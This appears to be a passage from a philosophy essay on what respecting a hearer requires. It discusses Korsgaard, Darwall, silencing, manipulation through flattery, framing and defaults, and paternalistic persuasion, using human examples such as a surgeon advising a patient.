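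This contrast differs from Korsgaard's. Habermas accepts strategic action in settings such as markets, where everyone understands that the others are pursuing their own success. The surgeon could openly offer Ruth a gap in his schedule on Friday and a private room, and she could accept knowing what he was doing. He would fail Korsgaard's test if he presented the gap as a medical reason for hurrying. That would be strategic action disguised as communicative action, and it would work only while Ruth was deceived.

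Communicative action also requires more than assent does. Ruth may agree to the operation mainly because she wants her husband to stop worrying, which the surgeon thinks is a poor reason. She has assented to the operation, but she and the surgeon haven't agreed on why she should have it.

Still, Habermas helps explain why it is wrong to cut off questions even when the hearer can refuse. By telling Ruth that she ought to have the operation, the surgeon has offered to back up what he says. If he then refuses to answer her questions, he withdraws that offer while still expecting her to believe him.

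Stephen Darwall reaches a related conclusion by analysing demands. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he describes second-personal address, in which a speaker treats herself and the hearer as accountable to each other. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), he summarises the account with the example of a man standing on a woman's foot. She could try to make him sympathise with her pain, perhaps just by whimpering, or she could demand that he move. The demand gives him a different kind of reason, which he can accept only if he also accepts her authority to make demands of him.

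Darwall argues that anyone who makes a demand must credit the other person with some authority. When a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, she expects him to obey because he recognises her right to give the order. If he disobeys, she will blame him, and blame makes sense only if he could see for himself that he was at fault. She must also accept that warning him of a punishment she is entitled to impose differs from simply threatening him with it. So even in a strict hierarchy, whoever gives an order presupposes that the recipient has the standing to ask whether it is legitimate.

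The private has that standing even though he can't refuse the push-ups without risking punishment. Darwall's argument therefore supports a power to object more than a power to refuse. It also concerns what the sergeant must presuppose, which may differ from what the private can do in practice. If she orders him to wash her car, he may have a right to complain but nobody to complain to. The argument doesn't apply to a mugger, who claims no authority over his victim and so doesn't contradict himself by ignoring her authority. Explaining what the mugger does wrong requires Korsgaard's test.

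Advice is different from a demand. Darwall says that someone can advise a friend to take her medicine, and add "Trust me", without assuming that the friend could see the reason for herself. So while the surgeon is only advising Ruth, Habermas gives her more standing to question him than Darwall does. But the surgeon will also make demands, such as that she tell him truthfully how much she drinks. By expecting her to answer to him for that, he accepts that he answers to her too, and she can object if he tells her sister what she said.

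### Being heard

Even if Ruth is free to say whatever she likes, the surgeon may still not understand her. Suppose she says, "I don't want this operation." He takes her for a nervous patient who needs reassurance, tells her everyone feels like that, and goes on arranging the date.

The philosophers Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby call failures of this kind silencing. They rely on J. L. Austin's idea of illocutionary acts, which are actions people perform in speaking, such as promising, warning and refusing. Hornsby explains that these acts belong to the use of language itself, whereas perlocutionary acts, such as alarming someone, involve further consequences of speaking. A person who suffers illocutionary silencing can still utter her words, unlike someone who is gagged, but they don't count as the act she meant to perform.

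Langton and Hornsby's main example is a woman who says "No!" to unwanted sex. According to *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal* (2011), they argue that pornography may create conditions in which her "No!" does not count as a refusal. It lacks uptake, meaning that the man does not recognise it as a refusal. In *Free speech and illocution* (1998), Hornsby and Langton therefore argue that free speech includes the freedom to perform illocutionary acts. McGowan, in *On Silencing and Sexual Refusal*, separates their account of silencing from their claims that pornography causes silencing and that silencing violates the right to free speech. Someone could doubt both claims and still accept that the surgeon has silenced Ruth.

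Alexander Bird objects that a refusal doesn't need uptake. On his view, Ruth has refused the operation whether or not the surgeon notices. *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal* defends Langton and Hornsby against him. For the power condition, it makes little difference who is right. Whether Ruth refused without effect or tried to refuse and failed, she couldn't stop the surgeon by saying no. He also can't argue that a failure to refuse amounts to consent, since saying nothing wouldn't have been consent either.

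A refusal can also fail even when the hearer understands it. In *Rape, Harassment and Refusal*, Mason develops McGowan's suggestion that a man may recognise that a woman is trying to refuse but think she lacks the authority to. The surgeon would be doing this if he heard Ruth's no and then asked her husband for his opinion. Mason argues that authority is partly a matter of convention, so women may sometimes really lack it. In a hospital where husbands customarily decide, Ruth might lack the conventional authority to refuse. She would still have the moral standing that Darwall describes, which would be a reason to change the custom.

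In the draft paper *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, Langton (2026) describes free speech as a matter of enabling speech as well as protecting it. A hearer's power to object also has to be enabled as well as protected. If Ruth speaks little English, her objections can be useless even if nobody forbids them. The surgeon needs to find an interpreter before he can treat her nod as an answer.

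### A veto and a share

Finally, suppose Ruth has every power except the power to change the terms. The surgeon listens to her and answers her questions, but he offers only keyhole surgery on 3 May. She would rather wait until after her son's wedding on the 10th. If she agrees to 3 May anyway, she has assented, because she knows what he is proposing and could stop it. A shopper who pays the marked price for a kettle assents in the same way.

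So possible assent requires that the hearer have an effective veto over what the speaker is trying to do. But Korsgaard also writes as if people were entitled to more than a veto. She says that everyone who contributes to a good end "gets to cast a vote on" it, and that rational beings have the prerogative of "a share in determining the destiny of things".

A veto and a share in a decision are different powers, and a person can have either without the other. Ruth's veto lets her prevent an operation on 3 May, but not bring about one in June. A share would give her some influence over the date, but other people might outvote her. If Ruth, her husband and two surgeons each had one vote on whether to remove her gallbladder, she would have an equal share in the decision and might still lose her gallbladder against her will. So a share can't replace a veto when the decision is about her own body.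 A share is more useful for four friends choosing a restaurant, because they might never agree on one if each of them could veto every suggestion.

Korsgaard supports her view with a remark from the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant writes there that reason has no dictatorial authority, and that its verdict is "always simply the agreement of free citizens", each of whom must be free to express objections or even a veto. Kant is discussing disputes about God and the soul rather than consultations, and he wants people to answer sceptics such as David Hume with arguments, not accuse them of treason. Ruth's refusal of the operation settles whether she has it, but a philosopher's refusal to agree that the soul is immortal doesn't settle whether it is. It only means that the others can't yet claim that reason has given its verdict.

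Kant also says that purely theoretical disputes never affect our practical interests, so he can let people object for as long as they like, whereas a surgeon has other patients waiting. The passage therefore supports the freedom to object more directly than it supports control over what happens. Korsgaard needs her further claim, that there can be no good reason for taking a decision out of someone else's hands, to get from Kant's remark to Ruth's veto.

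In the same chapter, Kant also criticises people who conceal doubts about their own assertions, and this complaint applies more directly to the surgeon. If he suspects that Ruth's pain has nothing to do with her gallstones and doesn't tell her, she is free to object but doesn't know the best objection.

A hearer is entitled to a share in a decision when the speaker has led her to think she has one. Suppose the surgeon says, "Let's work out together what's best", when he has already decided on 3 May and is letting Ruth talk only so that she will feel involved. She can still refuse the operation, but she will feel involved only if she doesn't realise that nothing she says will change the date. A surgeon who tells her that he can offer only 3 May because he retires on the 4th gives her no more say over the date, but he doesn't deceive her about it.

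Fixed terms can also be coercive. The surgeon might refuse to operate unless Ruth lets him film the operation for his website. If the hospital owes her the treatment, withholding it is an illegitimate penalty for refusing to be filmed, though the surgeon may call his terms an offer she is free to decline. By Dougherty's principle, her consent to the filming is invalid if she gives it to avoid that penalty.

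The power to change the subject matters even when the hearer has already used her veto. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, imagines a middle-aged woman visiting her parents, who keep urging her to eat her broccoli although she has protested. She can leave it on her plate, but Darwall thinks that even if the broccoli would do her good, her parents are treating her disrespectfully because they fail to recognise her authority to decide. Similarly, if Ruth understands the risk and has turned down the operation, a surgeon who rings her every Monday to ask whether she has changed her mind is refusing to let her close the subject. He may reasonably raise it again when her condition changes.

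### Power that depends on goodwill

Ruth might have all five powers and still have a complaint about how the surgeon regards them. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey 2022) criticises what it calls the Gate Opener Model, on which consent mainly serves to give people control over what others may do to them. Healey imagines a woman, Mary, who can put up a protective barrier by an act of will whenever her husband Ted tries to have sex with her against her wishes. Mary has complete control over whether it happens, but something is wrong with a marriage in which she needs the barrier because Ted ignores whether she consents.

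Healey instead proposes a Relational Model, on which consent also makes a valuable kind of relationship possible. In this relationship, one person treats the other's consent as a limit on what he may decide to do, and both understand that he does. That is, both take each other's consent seriously, both believe that they do, and each believes that the other believes it.

Suppose Ruth had a button that locked the operating theatre, and a surgeon would operate on her whenever the door was open. She would have an effective veto, but he would be showing her no respect. A hearer's power therefore isn't sufficient for respect. The speaker's reasons matter too, as Kleingeld argued when she required the speaker to make what he does conditional on consent. Healey thinks it matters to a patient that a surgeon she has just met is guided by her right to decide, though he is more cautious about this case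 than about friends and lovers, and he doubts that the model suits arm's-length business dealings. His caution seems justified, since a woman buying batteries can manage without any shared understanding with the cashier.

The opposite problem arises when a speaker treats the hearer well but could easily stop. In *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, Pettit (2021) holds that respectful treatment must be robust, meaning that it would continue even if the speaker's mood or interests changed. He compares respect to friendship. Someone who helps a friend only when it is convenient isn't really a friend, and a speaker who listens to people only when he is in a good mood doesn't respect them.

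Pettit bases his account on "converse", a cooperative exchange in which people offer each other reasons that each is free to accept or reject. He illustrates the need for robustness with Hegel's story of a master and a slave. Even if the master wants to talk things over as equals, both know that he can turn to force as soon as he disagrees, so the slave has to watch his words and, in Pettit's phrase, "keep the master sweet".

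Ruth would be in a similar position if the hospital allowed surgeons to stop a patient's pain relief without giving a reason. Her surgeon has never done this and always asks for her opinion, yet she tells him his explanation was very clear when she thinks it made no sense. If she can stop the operation only while he chooses to let her, he holds the power over the proceedings. Pettit's requirement is therefore a reasonable reading of Korsgaard's condition as well as an addition to it.

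Pettit accepts that respect may have to give way to a greater good, such as saving innocent lives. Ruth needs a surgeon with a settled disposition to accept her answer. Pettit can't mean that disrespect must be physically impossible, since any surgeon could mistreat a patient under anaesthetic. He adds that when one person has great power over another, even a sincere promise not to use it may not be credible without laws to back it up. A right to a second opinion would give Ruth protection that doesn't depend on the surgeon's kindness. A kind surgeon may not be to blame for the hospital's rule, and may have spent years trying to abolish it, but he should be slow to take Ruth's compliments as agreement.

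### Warnings, lectures and public signs

Much innocent speech seems to fail the power condition. Skaters who read a thin-ice sign beside a lake can't question it or change its terms, and they may have read it before they could decide not to. A lecturer talks to three hundred people, most of whom will never get to ask him anything. A stranger shouts "Car!" at someone stepping off the kerb. If speakers had to give their hearers power over the exchange, all of this would apparently be disrespectful.

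Korsgaard's test answers much of the objection, because it rules out only speech that depends on the hearer's powerlessness. The sign would warn skaters just as well if they could take it down, and the shout would still warn the pedestrian if he could silence it. A lecturer may ask people to save their questions until the end so that everyone can follow him. But if he bans questions because a student once found a mistake in his argument, he is relying on his audience's inability to object.

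Hearers can always refuse to do what the speaker wants, as the skaters can by ignoring the sign and going out on the ice, but this power isn't enough in every case. Suppose an employer makes his staff sit through a talk against joining a trade union and docks the pay of anyone who walks out. The staff can still join the union afterwards, but they can't refuse the talk. The employer is relying on that, because he knows the room would otherwise be empty.

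Pettit would reply to the objection differently. He points out that teasing someone or going for a walk with her isn't conversing with her, yet neither need be disrespectful. Respect requires us to treat people as able to exchange reasons with us, and we can do that without constantly exchanging reasons. On this view, the council that put up the sign respects the skaters if it would answer a question about the ice. This defense is plausible, but it rests on the council's attitude and leaves open how much power the skaters should have.

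Hearers need more power to answer a speaker when he claims more from them, as Darwall's contrast between advice and demands helps to show. Someone who puts up a sign warning that the ice is thin gives skaters a reason to stay off it without claiming any authority over them. If he writes "Keep off the ice. Fine £100" instead, he makes a demand, and anyone who has to pay the fine should be able to contest it.

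The hardest cases are those where the hearer doesn't want to hear something. Suppose Ruth tells the surgeon that she doesn't want to know how many patients die during the operation, and he tells her anyway. The figure is accurate, and he isn't asking her for anything, but she can't unhear it. Unlike the stranger who shouted "Car!", the surgeon had time to ask permission, and Ruth had already refused it. He might argue that she can't give informed consent without knowing the risk of death. If so, he should have told her that he couldn't operate unless she heard the figure, and let her decide whether to continue the conversation.

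## Persuasion and manipulation without lies or threats

A speaker can steer a hearer to the answer he wants while saying only true things and threatening nobody. He can choose which facts to mention first, when to bring them up and what mood to put her in beforehand. He hasn't lied to her and she is free to say no, so it isn't obvious that she lacks either knowledge or power.

Korsgaard writes that trying to control someone's actions and reactions "by any means except an appeal to reason" treats that person as a mere means. She applies this very strict standard even to small acts, such as withholding something, tidying up an anecdote or placing a certain emphasis to be sure of getting the reaction one wants. She thinks the temptation to do this may be strongest in close relationships. She cites a remark from Kant's lectures that whatever works against frankness "lowers the dignity of man".

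Taken literally, this would rule out a great deal of conversation. A woman telling friends how an airline lost her luggage saves the best part for the end because she wants them to laugh. A man with bad news for his brother makes tea first. Korsgaard raises the difficulty in a footnote, where she points out that an argument has to be presented somehow, and that a speaker can hardly address someone who loves or admires him without taking some advantage of those feelings. She thinks Kant neglected this problem but Plato didn't. On her reading, the *Symposium* is partly about whether a person may use his sex appeal to draw a listener's attention to reasons, instead of using it as a distraction.

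This suggests a narrower rule, which Korsgaard also attributes to Kant. Persuasion is wrong if it aims to distract the listener from the reasons she ought to use, or from those the speaker thinks she will use. The luggage story is acceptable under this rule, since it would be just as funny if the friends knew that the teller had rearranged it. But if the teller wants her friends to sign a letter of complaint and leaves out that she screamed at the airline's clerk, she is counting on their not knowing something they would take into account. People could live by the narrower rule, though most would have to change some habits.

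### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually call this sort of steering manipulation when they think it is wrong, but they disagree about what manipulation is. Mandava and Millum (2013), in *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants*, doubt that the everyday word stands for any single thing. There are four main proposals:

- **Bypassing reason.** The manipulator gets his result without the hearer's reasoning playing its proper part.
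- **Trickery.** The manipulator tries to make the hearer believe, want or feel something that she shouldn't, by the manipulator's own standards. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, and traces it to the philosopher Robert Noggle, but rejects it.
- **Pressure.** The manipulator makes refusing unpleasant without going as far as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging as a tactic, along with emotional blackmail, in which someone makes it clear that he will sulk or withdraw his friendship.
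- **Hidden influence.** The manipulator works on the hearer without her noticing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.

Four cases show how far these accounts differ.

Nadia wants her colleague Tom to write the department's annual report. Before asking, she tells him how much she admires his garden. She does admire it, but she says so to put him in a generous mood.

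A mother learns that her grown-up son is spending Christmas with his wife's parents. "Don't worry about me," she says. "I'll have soup." She does plan to have soup, and she thinks he has done nothing wrong, but she hopes he will feel guilty enough to cancel.

A surgeon wants a patient to agree to a dangerous heart operation. He says that 90 per cent of patients survive it, rather than that 10 per cent die, because he expects the word "survive" to persuade the patient.

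An employer enrols all new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out.

| Case | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Yes, if it works through Tom's mood | Yes, if Nadia thinks his mood is no reason to agree | No | Yes, unless he sees why she said it | Knowledge, if she needs him not to notice |
| Guilt | Only partly, since the son considers what he owes his mother | Yes | Yes | No | Neither, unless she would punish him for going |
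| Framing | Partly, since the patient weighs the risk but the wording tilts him | Yes, if the surgeon thinks the wording should make no difference | No | Yes | Knowledge |
| Default | Yes, if staff stay in through inertia | Not usually | Hardly any, if opting out is easy | No, if the employer explains it | Neither, if the explanation is clear and opting out is easy |

None of the accounts covers all four cases, and the two conditions don't follow any one of them.

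Flattery needn't be a trick. If Nadia told Tom that he writes better than anyone else in the department, she would be giving him a reason to do the report. Praising his garden would give him no such reason, but he may still laugh, ask what she wants, and agree because he is pleased. In that case he knows what she is doing, and she has not relied on his ignorance, although she may have been prepared to.

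Guilt is a harder case for Korsgaard, because the son knows what his mother is doing and can still go to his in-laws. Mandava and Millum describe a similar case, in which a Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower as a gift and then asks for a donation. The passer-by has no interest in supporting his society, but she pays because she feels bad about walking off with the flower. They call this motivational manipulation, which means getting someone to act on a desire that she would reject as a reason if she reflected. It can succeed even when the victim sees what is happening. They conclude that it disrespects her autonomy but leaves her consent valid, because she understands what she is agreeing to and has the same alternatives as before.

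That verdict seems right, and is further evidence that the two conditions aren't sufficient for respect. If the son's lack of power over his own guilt violated the conditions, then any speaker, even a doctor describing a famine, would need permission before making anyone feel anything. It would be different if he gave in because he feared a month of silence, which is arguably an illegitimate penalty in Dougherty's sense.

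Making someone feel guilty is not always manipulative either. If the son had promised to spend Christmas with his mother, he ought to feel guilty about breaking the promise, and by reminding him she would be appealing to his reason. Noggle's trickery account explains this well, because it makes manipulation depend on whether the mother thinks the guilt fits what he did. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centered because it depends on the influencer's own attitudes. This is also its weakness, since the account implies that a mother who sincerely believes visiting one's in-laws is a monstrous betrayal could make her son miserable every December without manipulating him.

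### Framing and defaults

The surgeon has to put the figure in some words, so he can't avoid framing it, but he can give it in terms of both survivors and deaths. If he would rather not, that suggests he is relying on the framing to get the patient's agreement. He could hardly say, "I'm talking about survivors because that makes people agree," and expect the words to work as well. He therefore fails Korsgaard's test, even though the patient has the correct number.

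Framing can also help people reason. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses a proposal by Dan Kahan, who studies how people's values affect their response to science. Kahan suggests presenting climate change to conservative audiences as an opportunity for business to innovate. McKenna argues that someone who changes her mind as a result may be rational, because the framing removes a block that kept her from considering the evidence. Similarly, a patient who hears "10 per cent die" may panic and take in nothing else. To keep the patient listening, a surgeon could say first that 90 per cent survive and then that 10 per cent die. The surgeon would be willing to explain why he chose that order.

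The pension scheme is an example of a nudge, a change in the background to people's choices that makes one choice more likely. Critics say that nudges bypass reasoning. The philosopher Neil Levy replies, as McKenna reports, that a default can work as a recommendation. If a new employee has grounds to trust her employer, its choice of default is some evidence that the scheme is a good idea, and she responds rationally by staying in it. McKenna accepts this for pensions but doubts that it holds for every nudge. Some urinals have a picture of a fly on them, which gives men something to aim at and so reduces splashing. The fly doesn't recommend anything. (He adds that researchers dispute how far nudges influence behaviour, and even whether they do.)

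Korsgaard's strict claim and her test give different answers about the fly. Whoever put it there is influencing people by something other than an appeal to reason, so by the strict claim he is treating them as mere means. The fly passes the test, because a man who knows what it is for will probably aim at it anyway, and he can aim elsewhere if he likes. The test's answer is more believable. The test also explains what would be wrong with a worse pension scheme. An employer who mentions enrolment only in clause 40 of the contract is relying on staff not knowing about it, and one who makes them fill in a nine-page form to leave the scheme is relying on their having little power to do so.

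### Leaving out a misleading truth

Someone can also manipulate with nothing but good arguments. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her strongly pro-choice position. She thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she does say is accurate, and she believes her conclusion is justified.

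Breakey calls this rational manipulation. It occurs only if Anna is trying to persuade Bob and he has no compelling reason to expect such omissions. A barrister or a salesman who leaves out the other side's best point isn't doing it, because listeners know to expect that. Someone who runs out of time after covering what she considers the most important arguments isn't doing it either. Anna's case is different because she presents herself as frank. Breakey objects that her method fails a "sunlight test", since it can't work if Bob understands it and consents to it.

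This is very close to Korsgaard's test, and Anna fails it for the same reason as the surgeon. Her case is a serious problem for two of the definitions. She hasn't bypassed Bob's reasoning, which is fully engaged. The trickery account has trouble condemning her because, by her own standards, she is leading him away from an error. She could easily tell Bob the facts instead and explain why she thinks they don't support the conclusion he might draw. He might not be convinced, but he would know what she was asking him to discount.

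### When offering reasons is an intrusion

Many people would say that Anna couldn't have wronged Bob if she had told him everything. Cholbi (2016) finds support for this idea in John Stuart Mill, who in some remarks rules out compelling or controlling others but allows reasoning with them, persuading them and entreating them. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker distrusts the hearer's ability to manage her own decision, conveys that distrust and intrudes on her deliberation.

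His main example is a father whose daughter, Claire, has a month to choose between offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. He is sure that philosophy would be a serious mistake and doubts that she will think the matter through. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law, and nothing she says could change his mind.

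Claire knows what her father is doing and can choose philosophy anyway, so she seems to have what Korsgaard requires. Tsai thinks he still wrongs her. The reasons for studying law put some rational pressure on her, and so does the fact that her father gives them when she had hoped to think for herself. Whatever she chooses, the decision will be less fully her own. McKenna adds the case of Craig, whose doctor argues at length for an assistive device. The doctor's arguments are good, but he doesn't have Craig's condition and can say little about what living with the device is like. He also controls which treatments Craig can get. McKenna concludes that a speaker can bring about a rational change of mind and still treat the hearer badly.

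Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but disagrees about why. He reads Tsai as saying that such persuasion is wrong because it makes the hearer's life less valuable, whereas he thinks it is wrong because the persuader acts against the hearer's will.

Suppose Claire had rung her father and asked for every figure he could find. She would have nothing to complain about, even though the figures would affect her deliberation just as much and her decision would be no more independent. Now suppose she had asked him to say nothing until she had made up her mind. He would have wronged her by producing his statistics, even if they did her no harm. Davis's explanation gives the right answer in both cases. It is also closer to Korsgaard's view, because it makes the fault a matter of who decides what happens in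 the conversation. The original case is less clear, since Claire hasn't said what she wants, but her father could have found out by asking whether she would like to hear his opinion.

Galley (2026), in the doctoral dissertation *The Ethics of Persuasion*, objects that all persuasion involves some distrust, since nobody offers evidence to a person he believes has already found it and weighed it correctly. So Galley treats each of Tsai's three conditions as a matter of degree. He finds the father's conduct objectionable because of the amount of material, the timing and, above all, the father's refusal to listen to Claire's reasons in return. If the father had sent her one article he thought she might have missed, and asked what she thought of it, he would hardly have insulted her. This seems right, and Tsai could accept most of it, since he claims only that giving reasons is sometimes paternalistic.

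Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of what she will come to believe. Epistemic paternalism describes only part of the trouble between Claire and her father. He would like her to have accurate beliefs about lawyers' salaries, but he mainly wants her to become a lawyer.

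### Marshall's trilemma

A speaker who asks permission, listens and gives honest reasons may still face a difficulty when the subject is politics. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, argues that trying to change someone's political beliefs usually involves some failure of respect, however the speaker goes about it. He relies on two psychological assumptions:

1. People maintain many of their political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends, and not because of the evidence.
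2. People take their political beliefs to show that they are good at judging evidence, or the people around them do.

People maintain a belief partly by weighing arguments for it and partly by choosing what to read, whom to ask and which implications to think about. Marshall, following Kahan, points out that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose her place in her community if she holds an opinion it rejects. So she may have good reason to keep the opinion her community accepts, though that reason is not evidence that the opinion is true.

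Suppose Carol thinks the danger of climate change is exaggerated. So does everyone in her bowls club, where she has spent most evenings since her husband died. Her nephew Ben wants to change her mind. He can ignore how sharing the belief helps her fit in at the club, discuss it with her openly, or use it without telling her.

If Ben ignores it and just sets out the evidence, Marshall thinks he is being insensitive. Carol is pursuing a decent aim, and Ben is trying to interfere with how she pursues it. He isn't entitled to disregard the friends she has just because she could perhaps, with effort, find others. Marshall compares this to throwing out the cardamom that someone was about to put in her soup because she could make a tasty soup without it.

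If Ben raises the subject openly, he has to say something like "You only believe that because of the bowls club." This is uncivil because it attacks Carol's view of herself as someone who judges the evidence. He could soften it by admitting that he holds his own opinion for the same sort of reason. But if that is true, he may be unable to urge his opinion on her in good faith, and if it is false, he is deceiving her.

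The remaining option is to use the personal reasons covertly, which Marshall regards as manipulative. His example is the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's work on door-to-door canvassing. Their canvassers listen without judging. They may ask a voter to recall a time when someone judged him for being different and then to think about what transgender people face, or they may tell him a story about a member of the group in question. The conversations, which usually take about ten minutes, shifted opinions by several percentage points for several months.

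The canvassers say which group they represent. But Marshall points out that they appear open-minded although their goal is to change the voter's attitude, and that they don't mention their training in techniques that lower people's defences. He thinks persuaders manipulate someone objectionably if they mislead her and approach her as a psychological subject instead of a fellow reasoner.

Insensitivity disregards a person's agency, which Marshall understands broadly as her pursuit of her aims. Manipulation disregards her rationality, and incivility may disregard either. All three options are only prima facie disrespectful, meaning that they count as disrespect unless something defeats the charge. A defeater can work in two ways. If Carol gave fully informed consent to a no-holds-barred argument, little or no disrespect would remain. If Ben had to be rude to her to prevent a disaster, he would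 be justified, but the reason against being rude would remain. He might owe her an apology, and she could reasonably resent what he had done. So Marshall describes himself as "pro-persuasion" and isn't telling people to stop arguing about politics.

The conclusion depends heavily on the two assumptions, and Marshall acknowledges that the evidence for them is limited. One large replication of Kahan's work found that social identity had a robust effect on how people evaluate evidence. But other research has found that information shifts people's views slightly whatever their politics, at least when researchers avoid cues about group identity. Marshall knows of no study that directly measures how far political beliefs are bound up with people's pride in their judgment. He infers a connection from indirect signs, such as a survey in which Americans tended to see their opponents as stupid more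 than immoral. He doesn't claim to know how many political beliefs fit his description. If Carol had no personal stake in her opinion and had simply read an inaccurate article, Ben could correct her without these worries.

Even for beliefs that do fit, some options are worse than others. An honest argument differs from throwing out the cardamom because Carol can reject the argument and go to the club as usual. Still, she may not be able to forget a good argument, so Marshall is right that Ben may deprive her of something she didn't agree to lose. Ben hasn't used her, but that possible loss is a reason for him to be tactful and to stop when she asks.

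The claim about covert use is more convincing, since the canvassers' plan may depend partly on voters' not knowing the technique. Marshall cites a study in which stories became less persuasive when people recognised the intent behind them. But probably not every tacit appeal to personal reasons depends on the hearer's ignorance. Ben might truthfully mention to Carol that two members of the bowls club have put solar panels on their roofs. If she asks why he brought it up, he can say he thought she might be worried about what her friends would think. She may be slightly embarrassed, but he hasn't misled her, and the fact is just as reassuring once she knows why he mentioned it.

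### Saying nothing instead

If every way of persuading Carol risks disrespecting her, Ben may decide to leave her alone. Marshall thinks this is sometimes best, but warns that it can be disrespectful too. "Neither of us is going to budge" is a better way to end an argument than "you're not going to budge."

Galley, whose doctoral committee Marshall chaired, makes a stronger case against silence. In his example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, stops at a diner. His waitress, Rebecca, who is five months pregnant, tells him that she will refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready but says nothing, because he decides that she is incapable of weighing it.

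Galley argues that David is treating Rebecca paternalistically, even though he has neither interfered with her nor acted for her good, as paternalism is usually thought to require. Galley follows Seana Shiffrin, who holds that an omission can be paternalistic. In Shiffrin's example, a woman refuses to help a friend with his carpentry because she thinks he relies on other people too much. By refusing without explanation, she puts her judgment in place of his, which she would not have done if she had told him her reason and persuaded him to try the work alone. David does the same when he decides, on Rebecca's behalf, that reasons are no use to her.

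Galley concludes that we have a prima facie obligation not to let distrust in people's capacity to reason make us give up on persuading them. David should assume that Rebecca has made a mistake, such as trusting bad sources, rather than that she is unable to think about vaccines. The obligation concerns his motive, so he does nothing wrong if he keeps quiet because he is tired or late for his lecture.

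Galley doesn't discuss one good reason for David's silence. Rebecca is at work, and she can't easily walk away from a customer or tell him to mind his own business. If David lectured her over his coffee, he would be taking advantage of that. He could ask whether she would like to hear why he disagrees, and make it easy for her to say no. This doesn't excuse him in the story, because he wasn't thinking about her position. But he isn't using her for anything either, so her complaint would be about contempt.

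Galley and Marshall can both be right, since each describes a consideration that other considerations may outweigh. Both also worry about people who treat those they disagree with as problems to manage. Galley extends this worry to speakers who act friendly, or appeal to a listener's existing values, because they don't trust the listener to follow an argument. As a view of friendliness in general, this is too suspicious. Ben can be kind to Carol because he is fond of her and also hope that his kindness helps her listen.

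The worry is stronger when experts address the public. McKenna discusses the philosopher Stephen John, who argues that scientists may sometimes be less than fully honest if this leads people to believe what science has established. For example, a climate scientist might give a policy-maker a single, falsely precise estimate because the policy-maker would ignore a more careful answer as too complicated. McKenna replies that this argument works, if at all, only where the stakes are extremely high. He adds that people who reject science often do so because they already suspect scientists of dishonesty, so the practice could make matters worse.

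A Kantian would also object, even if nobody ever found out, that the estimate persuades the policy-maker only because he doesn't know how rough it is. The scientist could say, "That's our best single figure, and I can show you the range." This takes hardly any longer and lets the policy-maker decide whether he needs to see the range.

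## Treating the hearer as someone who reasons

At a public meeting about a plan to make his street one-way, Frank tells the council's traffic engineer that it will encourage people to speed. He has overlooked the speed bumps. The engineer could repeat his remark in a silly voice to amuse the audience. She could humour him by telling him how clever he is, as if he were a small child. Or she could openly read him the recommended sentences from a page of guidance headed "Anxious residents". In each case, Frank can see exactly what she is doing, and he can answer back or go home. She isn't relying on his ignorance or powerlessness, so the exchange meets both conditions. He still has a complaint, because she never considered whether he had a reason for what he said.

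Korsgaard's comparison with tools explains how this complaint differs from the deceived lender's. The borrower treats the lender as something to use. The engineer isn't using Frank, but she treats him as if he had no more control over himself than a tool does, and as if his remarks had to be managed rather than answered. Korsgaard holds that Kant's duties of respect forbid this attitude even toward people we aren't using.

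### Looking for the truth in a mistake

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797, 6:463 in the standard edition), Kant says we have a duty to respect people even in the logical use of their reason, that is, in their thinking and judging. We should suppose that someone's mistake contains some truth and look for it, rather than call the mistake absurd. Kant adds that we should look for the misleading appearance that took the person in, because explaining how he came to make the mistake lets him keep his respect for his own understanding. This is also practical, since a speaker who denies that his opponent has any sense can hardly expect to convince him that he is wrong.

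Frank is right that drivers may go faster when they expect no oncoming traffic. He missed the speed bumps because they appear only on the second sheet of the plan. If the engineer tells him both things, she corrects him without suggesting that he is a fool.

A speaker can fulfil the duty of respect without admiring the hearer. Kant accepts that we can't always avoid thinking less of one person than of another. He objects to contempt, the judgment that a person has no worth at all, and to letting people see that we look down on them. He argues that moral criticism must also never turn into complete contempt, because that would imply that the wrongdoer could never improve.

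Korsgaard reads the passage as requiring "a generosity of attitude" towards other people's thoughts and motives. When someone is plainly mistaken, we ought to suppose that he has what he takes to be good reasons. We owe him this even if he probably doesn't, and he can't forfeit it. She adds that poor judgement doesn't disqualify anyone from the Kingdom of Ends, Kant's ideal community in which people always treat each other as ends. Bad character doesn't disqualify anyone either. *A Plausible Kantian Argument Against Moralism* points out that Kant's duties of respect don't depend on our moral assessment of the person we owe them to.

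A speaker can fulfil this duty and still be furious. Hill (1994), in *Respect for Humanity*, argues that angry accusation leaves room for the conversation to resume because it treats the other person as "one who can be reached", while cold contempt is "a signal that conversation is over". If the engineer loses her temper and tells Frank that he should have read the second sheet before wasting everybody's evening, she is rude, but she is at least blaming him for something he could have done better.

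### Arrogance, defamation and ridicule

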